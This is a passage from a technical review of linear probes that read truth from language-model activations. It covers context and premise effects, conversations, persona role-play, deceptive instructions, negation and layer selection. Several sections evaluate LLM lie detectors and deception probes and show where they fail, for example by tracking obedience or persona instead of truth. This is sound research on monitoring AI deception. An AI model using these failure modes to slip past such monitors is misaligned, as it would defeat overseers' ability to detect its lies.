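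Context can also change whether a single statement is read as true. "The children are wet" is more likely to be true after a sentence about children playing in water. Its activation should then move towards the true side, while the truth direction and the activations of unrelated statements stay the same.

When text before a statement changes a probe's score, the change may be correct, because the text bears on whether the statement is true, or a defect, because the score reflects something other than truth. Which it is depends on what the added text says.

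### Relevant and irrelevant premises

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) kept a statement fixed and changed the premises before it. One of their datasets, EntailmentBank, pairs school science questions with facts that support the right answer. In one example, the two premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during the northern hemisphere's winter. The statement after them gives either December or June as the time with the shortest period of daylight.

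The premises and the statement each end in "is correct" or "is incorrect". The probe reads the activations at the statement's last word. The researchers combine its scores for the two endings into one probability that the statement is true. The table gives the average probabilities from logistic regression probes on Llama2-7b, each at its most accurate layer.

| Text before the statement | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
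|---|---|---|
| Supporting premises | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supporting premises, marked incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting premises, marked incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contradicting premises | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The probabilities move in the right direction, even for a probe that never saw a premise in training. But irrelevant text moves them too. Schouten and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

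|p(after irrelevant text) − p(alone)| / |p(after the real premises) − p(alone)|

If the real premises raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.78 and an unrelated one lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25, the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.25/0.28, or about 0.9. For the probe trained without premises, the average ratio was 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for premises made of random characters. Training with premises reduced these to 0.58 and 0.52. The ratio ignores direction, so irrelevant text may move some probabilities up and others down, whereas the real premises consistently move them the right way. Random characters have no bearing on whether a statement is true, so at least the sensitivity to them is a defect.

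Premises marked "incorrect" are harder to interpret. A model could reasonably accept that label or rely on its own knowledge that the premise is true, and the two choices predict different probabilities. In the other dataset, SNLI, the premise describes a picture the model cannot see, so the model has only the text to rely on. Yet the probe trained with premises gave supported statements an average probability of 0.90 after an affirmed premise and 0.81 after one marked incorrect, compared with 0.51 without a premise. The probe seems to respond mostly to the description's content and too little to the word that rejects it.

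An intervention gives better evidence that some of the sensitivity comes from inference. Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of affirmed premises towards the false side in Llama2-13b. This lowered the probabilities of statements the premises supported, by about ten percentage points at most, and raised the probabilities of statements they contradicted. The model's processing of the statement therefore depends partly on where the premise lies along the truth direction.

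### Conversations

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested a fixed probe during conversations with Gemma 3 27B. After each turn they asked yes–no questions, supplied both answers and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". In the first conversation, the model was told that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly. After two worked examples, false answers scored higher on the probe than true ones.

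The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data and tried two longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed.

For each set of questions, the researchers computed a margin by subtracting the false answer's score from the true answer's and summing over the questions. A shift common to both answers cancels out, so it cannot explain a negative margin. If one general truth direction had rotated, the readings on the science questions should have failed too. Most likely, the direction stayed intact and particular answers moved to its other side.

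The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% without context to 0% after the conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe therefore tracked the answers the model would give in that context. In a staged argument between two copies of a model, the probe's scores went back and forth as the speaker changed, which is hard to explain as a lasting change in the model's knowledge. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing.

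### Role-play

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) decide that a probe shouldn't treat "The Earth is flat" as true when the model is playing a flat-earther, because users see the same false claim whatever the reason for it. They define truth by the model's default belief, which is what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and keep only questions where this belief agrees with the facts.

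The dataset has 15 personas, including an astrologer, a wizard and a medieval physician. In the first test, true answers follow a helpful-assistant prompt and false ones follow a persona prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second test, both follow the persona prompt. The true answers have the same wording as in the first test, and only the text before them changes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

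| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements in chat format, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

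The researchers compute a separate AUROC for each persona, so the second column would not change if a persona prompt shifted everything after it equally. An AUROC of 0.328 means the probe tends to rank the persona's falsehoods above the facts.

The compliance test examines one possible reason. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Most probes strongly preferred the wrong answers, so they evidently respond to whether the model follows instructions. This is a clear defect because the formatting rule has no bearing on the sum.

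Obedience does not explain all the persona results. The probe trained on chat-format statements failed the compliance test but did well on personas. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on compliance and on two similar tests, but had an AUROC of 0.171 with the same persona prompt.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions where the model is told to give the false answer, with both the true and false answers supplied and labelled by whether they are factually correct. Its perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since the training data already separate truth from obedience. The persona score is more informative because the training data contain no personas. It shows that one direction can separate fact from falsehood across quite different contexts, so the other probes' failures do not prove that truth can no longer be read from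 the activations.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained on reversed answers, but their probe failed on topics from the conversation. The two studies use different reading tokens and questions, and von Klinski and colleagues test only a single turn after a short prompt. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakra conversation would show whether it also works in longer contexts.

### Instructions to lie

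A direct instruction to lie can reverse a model's answers, even without a role or evidence in the prompt. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* compares truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions placed before the same statements. On simple affirmative statements, 97% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers were correct under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

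The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each instruction, they averaged these features over all statements about cities. In Llama, the averages under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those under truthful and neutral instructions stayed close.

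Comparing averages mostly detects shifts. In the two-dimensional example, even a 180° rotation leaves the overall average unchanged. The divergence therefore shows that the deceptive prompt changes the activations, but not that the truth direction has flipped, and words such as "dishonest" may be partly responsible for that change in activations.

The paper's probes don't show whether rotation occurs either, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer that instruction calls for. If those answers are the reverse of the truth, flipping the probe's sign makes it predict the truth. Truth is therefore still readable with a new probe. To test for rotation, the researchers would have to apply the probe trained under the truthful instruction to activations recorded under the deceptive one.

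### After the user speaks again

Tran found that a frozen probe gave higher scores to wrong answers when the model repeated them, and also varied what the user said between the two replies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on average when the user simply asked again and the answer stayed wrong. It rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a right answer.

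The increase after a plain repeat question could come from a shift that adds the same amount to every raw score. The average increase over all 200 answers was 0.15, and the 81 wrong answers account for almost all of it (81 × 0.38 / 200 ≈ 0.15). A shift would produce this pattern if the correct answers already scored close to 1, where σ is nearly flat. Recentring the second-turn activations would test this explanation.

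After the user argued for a wrong answer, the frozen probe's AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65. A shift cannot explain this drop, because adding a constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. Some of the answers had also changed, and the new ones may have been harder to judge. But when the model was asked whether its own answer was true, the AUROC of the probability it gave stayed at about 0.86. The model could therefore still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though the probe did so poorly.

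### Typos, punctuation and word order

The words of the statement also come before the full stop, so a typo in one of them can change the final reading. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests this with one to five random character edits, stray punctuation marks and inverted word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars*. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original statements, but these fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model.

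The decline varied greatly between models. The slope for a linear probe was −0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, −0.46 for the 8-billion one and 0.00 for Gemma-3-4B (a more negative slope means a faster decline). A flat slope can also mean that the probe was not very accurate to begin with, which is why the researchers left a 1-billion-parameter Llama out of their comparison of model sizes.

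Each altered version had its own newly trained probe, so a shift or rotation cannot explain the decline. True and false statements became harder to separate at the position and layer tested. Some of the loss may come from edits that damaged the decisive word, or from keeping the layer that worked best on the original text. But a misplaced comma does not change whether a statement is true, so if one reduces separation, the weakness is in the model's activations and not only in the probe. A probe trained on the original text and applied to messy text would have this loss in addition to any caused by a shift or rotation.

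### Separating the two interpretations

To tell a defect from correct behaviour, an experiment has to vary the evidence and the expected answer separately. Take the statement "The museum is open today." and put three different texts before it:

- **Evidence:** a notice that the museum opens every day.
- **Evidence and an instruction:** the same notice, followed by a request to answer falsely.
- **Irrelevant text:** a notice of the same length about a bus route.

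If a probe tracks truth, its score should be higher after the first text than with no context, about the same after the second text as after the first, and unchanged after the third. If the score drops after the second text, the probe follows the expected answer. If it changes after the third, irrelevant words affect the probe's score.

The experiment should also include unrelated facts, such as the location of Paris, after each text. If the probe still ranks these facts correctly while the score for the museum statement changes, the truth direction is intact. If the probe ranks them badly but a newly trained probe ranks them well, the direction has changed.

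The right label also depends on the purpose. Someone checking a summary against a document wants the score to follow the document, even where it is wrong, while someone looking for falsehoods in role-play wants the score to follow the facts. The training data therefore need examples where the context and the facts disagree, labelled for the intended use.

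## In which layers can truth be read?

Most of the earlier results about tokens, cues and context came from one layer per model, and some would change if the probe read a few layers lower or higher. A layer sweep measures how much the layer matters by training one probe per layer with the same reading position and template.

For simple factual statements, the score typically starts near chance, rises steeply in the early-middle layers, stays high over a wide range of layers and then often declines slightly.

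### The rise and the plateau

Before the first layer, a closing full stop has the same activation in every statement, so a probe there has an AUROC of 0.5. When Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along their main directions of variation, the early layers were still uninformative. True and false statements quickly separated in the early-middle layers. More complex statements, such as two claims joined by "and", separated in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model starts with surface features of the text and builds more abstract ones from them, although the plots alone can't confirm this.

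Newer layer sweeps mostly find that the truth signal peaks in the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports this for all of its models and datasets. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), truthfulness is strongest in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, while toxicity and sentiment consolidate in later layers.

The most useful numbers come from Sadeghi and Becker, who read the last token of true and false TruthfulQA answers at ten depths in three models. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe at each depth.

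| Share of depth | Layer (LLaMA and Qwen / Gemma) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 4 / 6 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| 0.25 | 8 / 12 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.894 |
| 0.3125 | 10 / 15 | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.927 |
| 0.375 | 12 / 18 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| 0.4375 | 14 / 21 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| 0.5 | 16 / 24 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| 0.5625 | 18 / 27 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
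| 0.625 | 20 / 30 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
| 0.75 | 24 / 36 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| 0.875 | 28 / 42 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

From three eighths of the depth upwards, each model's AUROC varies by at most 0.028, so a probe needed only for this dataset could use almost any layer in that range.

The scores at one eighth of the depth are surprisingly high, possibly because true and false TruthfulQA answers differ in phrasing, which a probe could detect before the model has processed the claim. Sadeghi and Becker's sweep doesn't separate phrasing from truth.

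The plateau is partly explained by the residual stream being a running sum, so information about truth that a few heads add stays readable in later layers unless something cancels it or other variation obscures it. Li and colleagues found that many attention heads in each layer were no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones, while the best head, in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy on validation data.

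Early researchers tended to look at higher layers. Azaria and Mitchell reached an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they compared five layers, from the 16th to the last, in OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which both have 32 layers. Because they tested no layer in the first half below the 16th, their comparison could not have shown that truth was already readable at three eighths of the depth.

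### Why does the score fall in late layers?

In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, AUROC falls by about 0.02 from the best layer to the last one tested in all three models. In LLaMA, this raises the share of true–false pairs that the probe ranks wrongly by more than half, from 4.0% to 6.3%. The fall is too large to plausibly be noise in any one model, but the three models share the same questions, so they are not independent tests.

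Not every layer sweep shows a decline in accuracy. *DePass* (2025) trained probes at every layer of several Llama and Qwen models, using CounterFact and TruthfulQA. Accuracy generally improved with depth and often exceeded 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

None of these studies directly tests an explanation for the decline in the cases where it occurs. At least two are possible. Later layers might cancel part of the truth signal, or they might leave it intact and add unrelated variation. A modest amount of added variation would be enough. LLaMA's best AUROC of 0.960 corresponds to a separation of about 2.48 standard deviations between the true and false averages. If later layers raised the variance along the probe's direction by 30%, the separation would shrink to 2.48/√1.3 ≈ 2.17, giving an AUROC of about 0.938, close to the measured 0.937. Comparing the gap between the averages with the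 spread around them at each layer would show which of these two is happening.

A popular explanation for this added variation is that the last layers return to representing individual tokens because the model must predict the next one. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) offers indirect support. Its probes for identifying the current token from its activation performed worst in roughly the middle half of the network, where truth is usually easiest to read. Token information is therefore easier to read in late layers than in the middle. The paper warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meaning.

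But this can't be the whole explanation when every statement ends in a full stop, because the current token is then always the same. The extra variation would have to come from something else, such as the model's predictions for the next sentence.

By contrast, the probes in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* predict the instructed answer just before the model gives it. Their accuracy peaks around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and later layers keep the information. This fits the next-token explanation, because the next token at this position is the verdict, and preparing to predict it should preserve the signal. However, the position, data and target all differ from those of Sadeghi and Becker. A layer sweep over the same statements with and without a cue would be a better test.

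Even where the probe's score barely falls, changing the activations can have much less effect on which answer the model prefers. Sadeghi and Becker also added the difference between the average true and false activations to the model's activations at each depth. They then measured how much this raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the most likely wrong one. In LLaMA, the effect was 0.455 at layer 10, 0.333 at layer 14 and only 0.011 at layer 28, where the probe's AUROC was still 0.937, almost as high as at the earlier layers.

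This may be partly because a late change passes through fewer remaining layers. For sentiment, however, the effect in LLaMA was larger at layer 28 than at layer 14. The sentiment test measured the probabilities of words such as "great" and "terrible" immediately afterwards, and a late change can raise or lower these directly.

### How negation changes the picture

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, and the failure depends heavily on the layer. Marks and Tegmark compared affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two groups, so false negated statements fell on the same side as true affirmative ones. At layer 12 the two directions were roughly at right angles, and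 in later layers they lined up.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a close association is a sign of truth in affirmative statements but of falsehood in negated ones. Later layers would then represent something closer to truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had described the same problem with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false whatever the polarity. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, does so for affirmative statements and reverses for negated ones. We can write an activation as

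h = average + τ t_G + τ p t_P + everything else

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The average true activation minus the average false one is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have squared lengths G and P, the cosine of the angle between these two differences is

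(G − P) / (G + P)

This is close to −1 if the polarity-dependent direction dominates, 0 if the two are equally strong, and close to 1 if the general direction dominates. The formula gives Marks and Tegmark's three stages when G grows relative to P.

Poulis and colleagues measured what share of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The values in the last column come from the formula above, assuming these shares are proportional to P and G.

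| Layer | Share of polarity-dependent direction | Share of general direction | Implied angle between affirmative and negated truth directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | about 126° |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 90° |
| 16 | declining | larger than the polarity-dependent share | below 90° |

The transfer results fit this well. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements about cities. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well.

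At layer 7, the cosine is (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58. If a probe along the affirmative difference separates affirmative statements by 6 standard deviations, it would separate negated ones by about −3.5, which gives an AUROC of about 0.007. The experiment's probes used logistic regression, so this calculation matches their results only approximately.

Layer 12 is also where Bürger and colleagues found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, and the equal shares in the table are consistent with that. But Poulis and colleagues argue that the two dimensions reflect a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. A few layers later, the general direction accounts for most of the truth signal.

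This narrows the scope of the two-dimensional account but doesn't refute it at layer 12, where a probe still needs training examples of both polarities to find the general direction. Poulis and colleagues also claim that the model has not yet computed the truth direction at layer 7. That is harder to establish, because the general direction already has a share of about 0.10 there. They trained each probe on only one type of statement, and a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together might have found that direction.

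*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes, similarly strongly, that the model determines truth in its early to middle steps, citing 94% accuracy at layer 12 on a test set of unambiguous statements. The accuracy shows that truth can be read by that layer. But the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are still about perpendicular there, so the processing evidently continues in later layers.

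### What a flat curve can hide

The same algebra explains why a sweep within one dataset can be misleading. The gap between true and false statements along the affirmative truth direction grows with G + P for affirmative statements and with G − P for negated ones. If P falls while G rises by the same amount, G + P doesn't change, but G − P can go from strongly negative to strongly positive.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC curve for affirmative city statements is flat and nearly perfect from layer 4. It doesn't show that a probe from layer 7 would rank negated statements backwards while a probe from a middle layer would rank them correctly. Once AUROC reaches 1, it also can't show any further growth in the separation between true and false statements.

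Any feature that correlates with truth in the training data, not just negation, can play the role of t_P, and its strength can change with depth. Sadeghi and Becker's sweep has the same limitation because all of its true and false answers come from TruthfulQA. The flat part of their curves therefore doesn't show that layers 12 and 28 would do equally well on another dataset.

The truth directions also change during the plateau, so two layers can have the same score but quite different directions. Poulis and colleagues compared the directions from every pair of layers. For simple city facts, negations and conjunctions, directions from early layers differed from one another, while those from late layers were much more similar, with a sharp transition in the middle.

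Reading from a late layer doesn't guarantee that a classifier will transfer to negated statements, though. In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier on late layers of LLaMA-30b, because they expected the model to evaluate a statement only after processing its words and grammar. Most of their classifiers did worse than chance on negated statements, a failure that Poulis and colleagues see mainly in early layers. The model was older, the classifier was a small neural network and the statements were more varied than those about cities, so it is unclear which difference matters.

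Model size may matter too. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter version both forms shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more general concepts. It may therefore be safe to read truth at a given layer of a larger model even if a smaller one still confuses truth with something else at the same relative depth.

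### Arithmetic and counting emerge later

The early rise applies to claims that the model can check by recalling one or two facts. Poulis and colleagues also tested equations and statements that require counting. The table shows where truth became readable in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and how much of the variation at layer 25 lay along each task's truth direction.

| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable | Share of variance at layer 25 |
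|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | From layer 4 | 17.0% |
| Two facts | Two city statements joined by "and" | Early to middle layers | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | The same with a longer list | Late, and less clearly | 1.1% |
| One-step arithmetic | "37 + 15 = 52." | Late | 1.0% |
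| Three-step arithmetic | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | Late, and less clearly | 0.5% |

For one-step arithmetic, the AUROC was still only about 0.65 at layer 12, whereas for city statements it had been nearly perfect since much earlier layers. This is probably because the model has to compute the result before it can compare it with the number in the statement. Computations that depend on each other have to happen in successive layers, so the truth of a claim that needs more steps can only become readable in later layers.

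The model can handle lists of two cities without counting, which would explain why they look like an exception. It can check whether each city is in the country, much as it checks two facts joined by "and". Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and longer lists made it only slightly worse. At layer 25, probes trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the longer lists. The probes trained on lists of two had probably learned to read the result of checking each city.

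One-step equations are separable at layer 25, but their truth direction accounts for only about 1% of the variation (last column). A signal this small might not show up in plots of the largest directions of variation, like those of Marks and Tegmark, even where a trained probe would find it.

Harder statements in these tasks are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out that length contributes to the effect. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Asking the model to judge correctness can make truth emerge even later, especially for counting over two cities.

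### Best layers for the model's own answers

The best layer often comes later for answers that the model writes itself. Mrykhin and Malykh looked for the best layer in each of their three Qwen3 models at both reading positions, on TriviaQA, GSM8K (mathematics) and MedQA (medicine). Each entry in the table is a median of three best layers, one per dataset in the first three rows and one per model in the others.

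| Model or dataset | Before generation: share of depth | Layers from the end | Second-last token: share of depth | Layers from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) | 0.68 | 9 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 0.69 | 11 | 0.69 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers) | 0.83 | 11 | 0.89 | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 0.58 | 15 | 0.68 | 15 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 11 | 0.69 | 9 |
| MedQA | 0.83 | 9 | 0.89 | 3 |

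Sadeghi and Becker's truth probes peaked at shallower depths than all of these, between 0.44 and 0.5. Multi-step reasoning could explain the difference for mathematics, as it might for Poulis and colleagues' equations, but not for trivia. The models and targets also differ.

Mrykhin and Malykh suggest that distance from the final layer describes the best layer more consistently than relative depth does. Across the three model sizes, that distance is between 7 and 11 layers. It varies more across datasets, ranging at the second-last token from 3 layers for medical questions to 15 for trivia.

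Medians of three values are unreliable, and at least one of the nine combinations may carry no information about the best layer. On medical questions, the plain linear probe for the smallest model had an AUROC of only 0.514, barely better than guessing, so its highest-scoring layer may be close to a random pick.

The best layer can also be far from another that works almost as well. Sadeghi and Becker ran a layer sweep with a related target, whether a correct answer appeared among six attempts at a PopQA trivia question, reading from the last prompt token. In LLaMA, layer 28 was best, with an AUROC of 0.921, but layer 14, the best for truth, reached 0.915. Mrykhin and Malykh's medians don't show how much worse a probe would do at half the depth, so the two sets of results may conflict less than their best layers suggest.

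Finding the layer that works best within one of these datasets gives little reason to expect that a probe there will work on new kinds of question. When Mrykhin and Malykh tested plain linear probes for Gemma 3 12B on a dataset left out of training, the AUROCs were 0.55 for trivia, 0.51 for medical questions and 0.57 for mathematics, all close to guessing.

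## How should the layer be chosen?

A layer can be a good choice because a new probe trained there works well, or because a probe already trained there keeps working on new kinds of text. Most ways of picking a layer measure how well true and false statements separate within one dataset, which is closer to testing the first property. Someone who wants to monitor a model usually needs both, because labelled examples of the texts that matter are scarce.

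| Method | Data needed to pick the layer | What researchers compare across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Matched pairs of prompts | How far the model's answer moves after a swap |
| Variance ratio | Labelled statements | Distance between the true and false averages, relative to the spread |
| Validation score | Labelled statements, split into parts | The probe's score on statements left out of training |
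| Average over other domains | Labelled statements on several topics or in several formats | The probe's average score on domains left out of training |
| Fixed depth | None | Nothing |
| Shape of the activations | Unlabelled texts | For example, how many dimensions the activations fill |

### Effects on the model's answer

Marks and Tegmark chose their layer by patching. They took the latest layer where swapping activations at the full stop shifted the model's answer. This method requires true and false prompts with the same number of tokens, so that positions match, and a model that can answer the question.

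The layers with the largest effect may not be the ones where a probe works best. Bajwa and Poesio measured both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although they added a direction to the activations instead of swapping them. They looked for the five consecutive layers where this changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript the most. For deception these were layers 11 to 15, and detection worked best at layer 12. For sycophancy and high stakes they were layers 6 to 10, but detection worked best at layers 19 and 20, so choosing the probe's layer by the size of the effect would have put it at least nine layers too low.

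### The variance ratio

The variance ratio needs labels but no probe. For each of the d numbers in an activation, let m_T and m_F be its averages over true and false statements, m its overall average, and v_T and v_F its variances within the two groups. With equally many true and false statements, a common version of the ratio is

B = ½[(m_T − m)² + (m_F − m)²], W = ½(v_T + v_F), R = the average of B/W over all d numbers

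Suppose the first number in an activation averages 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, with a variance of 4 in each group. Then the overall mean m is 2, the between-group variance B is 1, the within-group variance W is 4, and B/W is 0.25. If the second number has the same average in both groups, its B/W is 0. If the activation has only these two numbers, R is the average of their ratios, 0.125. Researchers compute R for every layer and choose the layer with the highest value.

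The formula treats each number separately, so it misses what a probe could gain by combining them. Suppose both numbers in the example contain the same noise. A probe can subtract the second from the first, which removes the noise and separates true from false perfectly, but R is still only 0.125.

Something similar happens in real activations. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested probes on correct and incorrect answers, using three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scoring each answer along the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers gave a mean AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.920 for a method that also corrects for correlated noise and 0.952 for logistic regression. When they ranked layers by the distance between the averages in standard deviations, a measure closely related to the variance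 ratio, the top-ranked layers were scattered, whereas probes worked best in a band of neighbouring layers.

The ratio also depends on the statements used to compute it. Poulis and colleagues computed it for all their factual and arithmetic tasks and found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks. They concluded that no single layer is best for every task, so they trained probes at every layer.

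Negation shows how a peak can mislead. In a simple example, an activation has two numbers. The general truth direction lies along the first and has squared length G, and the polarity-dependent direction lies along the second and has squared length P. Everything else adds a variance of 1 to each number. For affirmative statements alone, R = (G + P)/2. If the data contain as many negated statements as affirmative ones, the polarity-dependent part cancels out of the averages and R = G/2.

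| Layer | G | P | R, affirmative only | R, both polarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Later | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Choosing the layer using only affirmative statements favours the early layer, where a probe trained on those statements would rank negated statements backwards. Adding negated statements reverses the choice. Both columns use the same formula, so the data used to pick the layer can matter more than the method.

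### Validation scores

The most direct method is to train a probe at every layer and compare their scores on data the probes have not seen. When data is limited, researchers often use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the training data into five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They then choose the layer with the highest average score.

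This measures how well a probe can perform, including the gains from combining numbers, which the variance ratio misses. Lee and colleagues report that scoring every layer on 5,000 examples takes only about 30 seconds on one GPU.

Near-perfect scores leave little basis for choosing between layers. Bajwa and Poesio used five-fold cross-validation, keeping both members of each honest–deceptive pair in the same fold. For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 in every layer from 11 to 20 and 1.000 in layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12, the earlier of the two. At that layer, the best of their five probes reached only 0.706 on 742 role-play examples in which the honest and deceptive answers differ.

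The ten leading layers differed by at most 0.004 on the training data, too little to predict how they would rank on the role-play examples. Bajwa and Poesio fitted their detection probes only at the chosen layer, so it's unclear whether another layer would have worked better. They note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on the same test with a 70-billion-parameter model, and suggest that model size explains the gap. But the two studies also chose their layers differently, so comparing their results can't show whether size is the reason.

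### When validation picks layer 4

von Klinski and colleagues ran into a clearer failure when they compared lie detectors on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. For each probe, they set aside part of its training data for validation and took the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. For eight of the ten probes in their main results, this gave a layer between 18 and 34, counting from zero. For the other two it gave layers 4 and 5.

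The training data may explain this. The first probe learns from true facts that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The validation examples follow the same instructions, so a probe can score very well by detecting traces of the instruction's wording, which attention can carry into the fact within a few layers. The second probe is the difference between the activations at "Yes" and "No" after a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" These two words have different embeddings, so they are easy to tell apart even in the earliest layers. If later layers scored equally high, the rule of choosing the earliest one would have excluded them.

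The researchers therefore chose new layers for these two probes, 22 and 36, using scores on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play. They say this change gives the two probes an advantage. It follows the practice of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who designed the probes. The table compares the probes' AUROCs at the old and new layers on all five tests.

| Test | Honesty-instruction probe, layer 4 | Layer 22 | Yes–no probe, layer 5 | Layer 36 |
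|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false answers after separate prompts | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both after the same persona prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| Earlier examples make the false answer more likely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| The persona privately believes the false answer | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| The false answer obeys a formatting rule | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

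At the early layers, most of the scores were close to 0.5. The later layers did better in only five of the ten comparisons. From the early to the later layers, the average over the five tests fell slightly for the first probe, from 0.54 to 0.52, and rose from 0.43 to 0.49 for the second.

Yet the later layers separated true from false answers more strongly in all ten comparisons, counting separation in either direction. For example, the first probe's score on the formatting test went from 0.520 at layer 4, where it could hardly tell the answers apart, to 0.170 at layer 22, where it mostly ranked the false answer higher. The later layers gave the probes stronger signals, but the training data had not taught the probes to follow truth when it conflicts with obedience or likelihood.

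Validation data of the same kind as the training data could not have revealed this problem, because a probe that detects the instruction does equally well on both. A different tie-breaking rule would probably have avoided layer 4, but it would not have corrected the probe's direction.

### Scores on other domains

A better approach is to choose the layer using data where the likely shortcuts fail. Suppose researchers have labelled statements about cities, medicines and arithmetic, some of them negated. At each layer, they train a probe on all domains but one, score it on the one left out, and repeat for each domain. They then average the scores at each layer and choose the layer with the highest average. They should not use the new texts to make this choice, so that those texts can still serve as a test.

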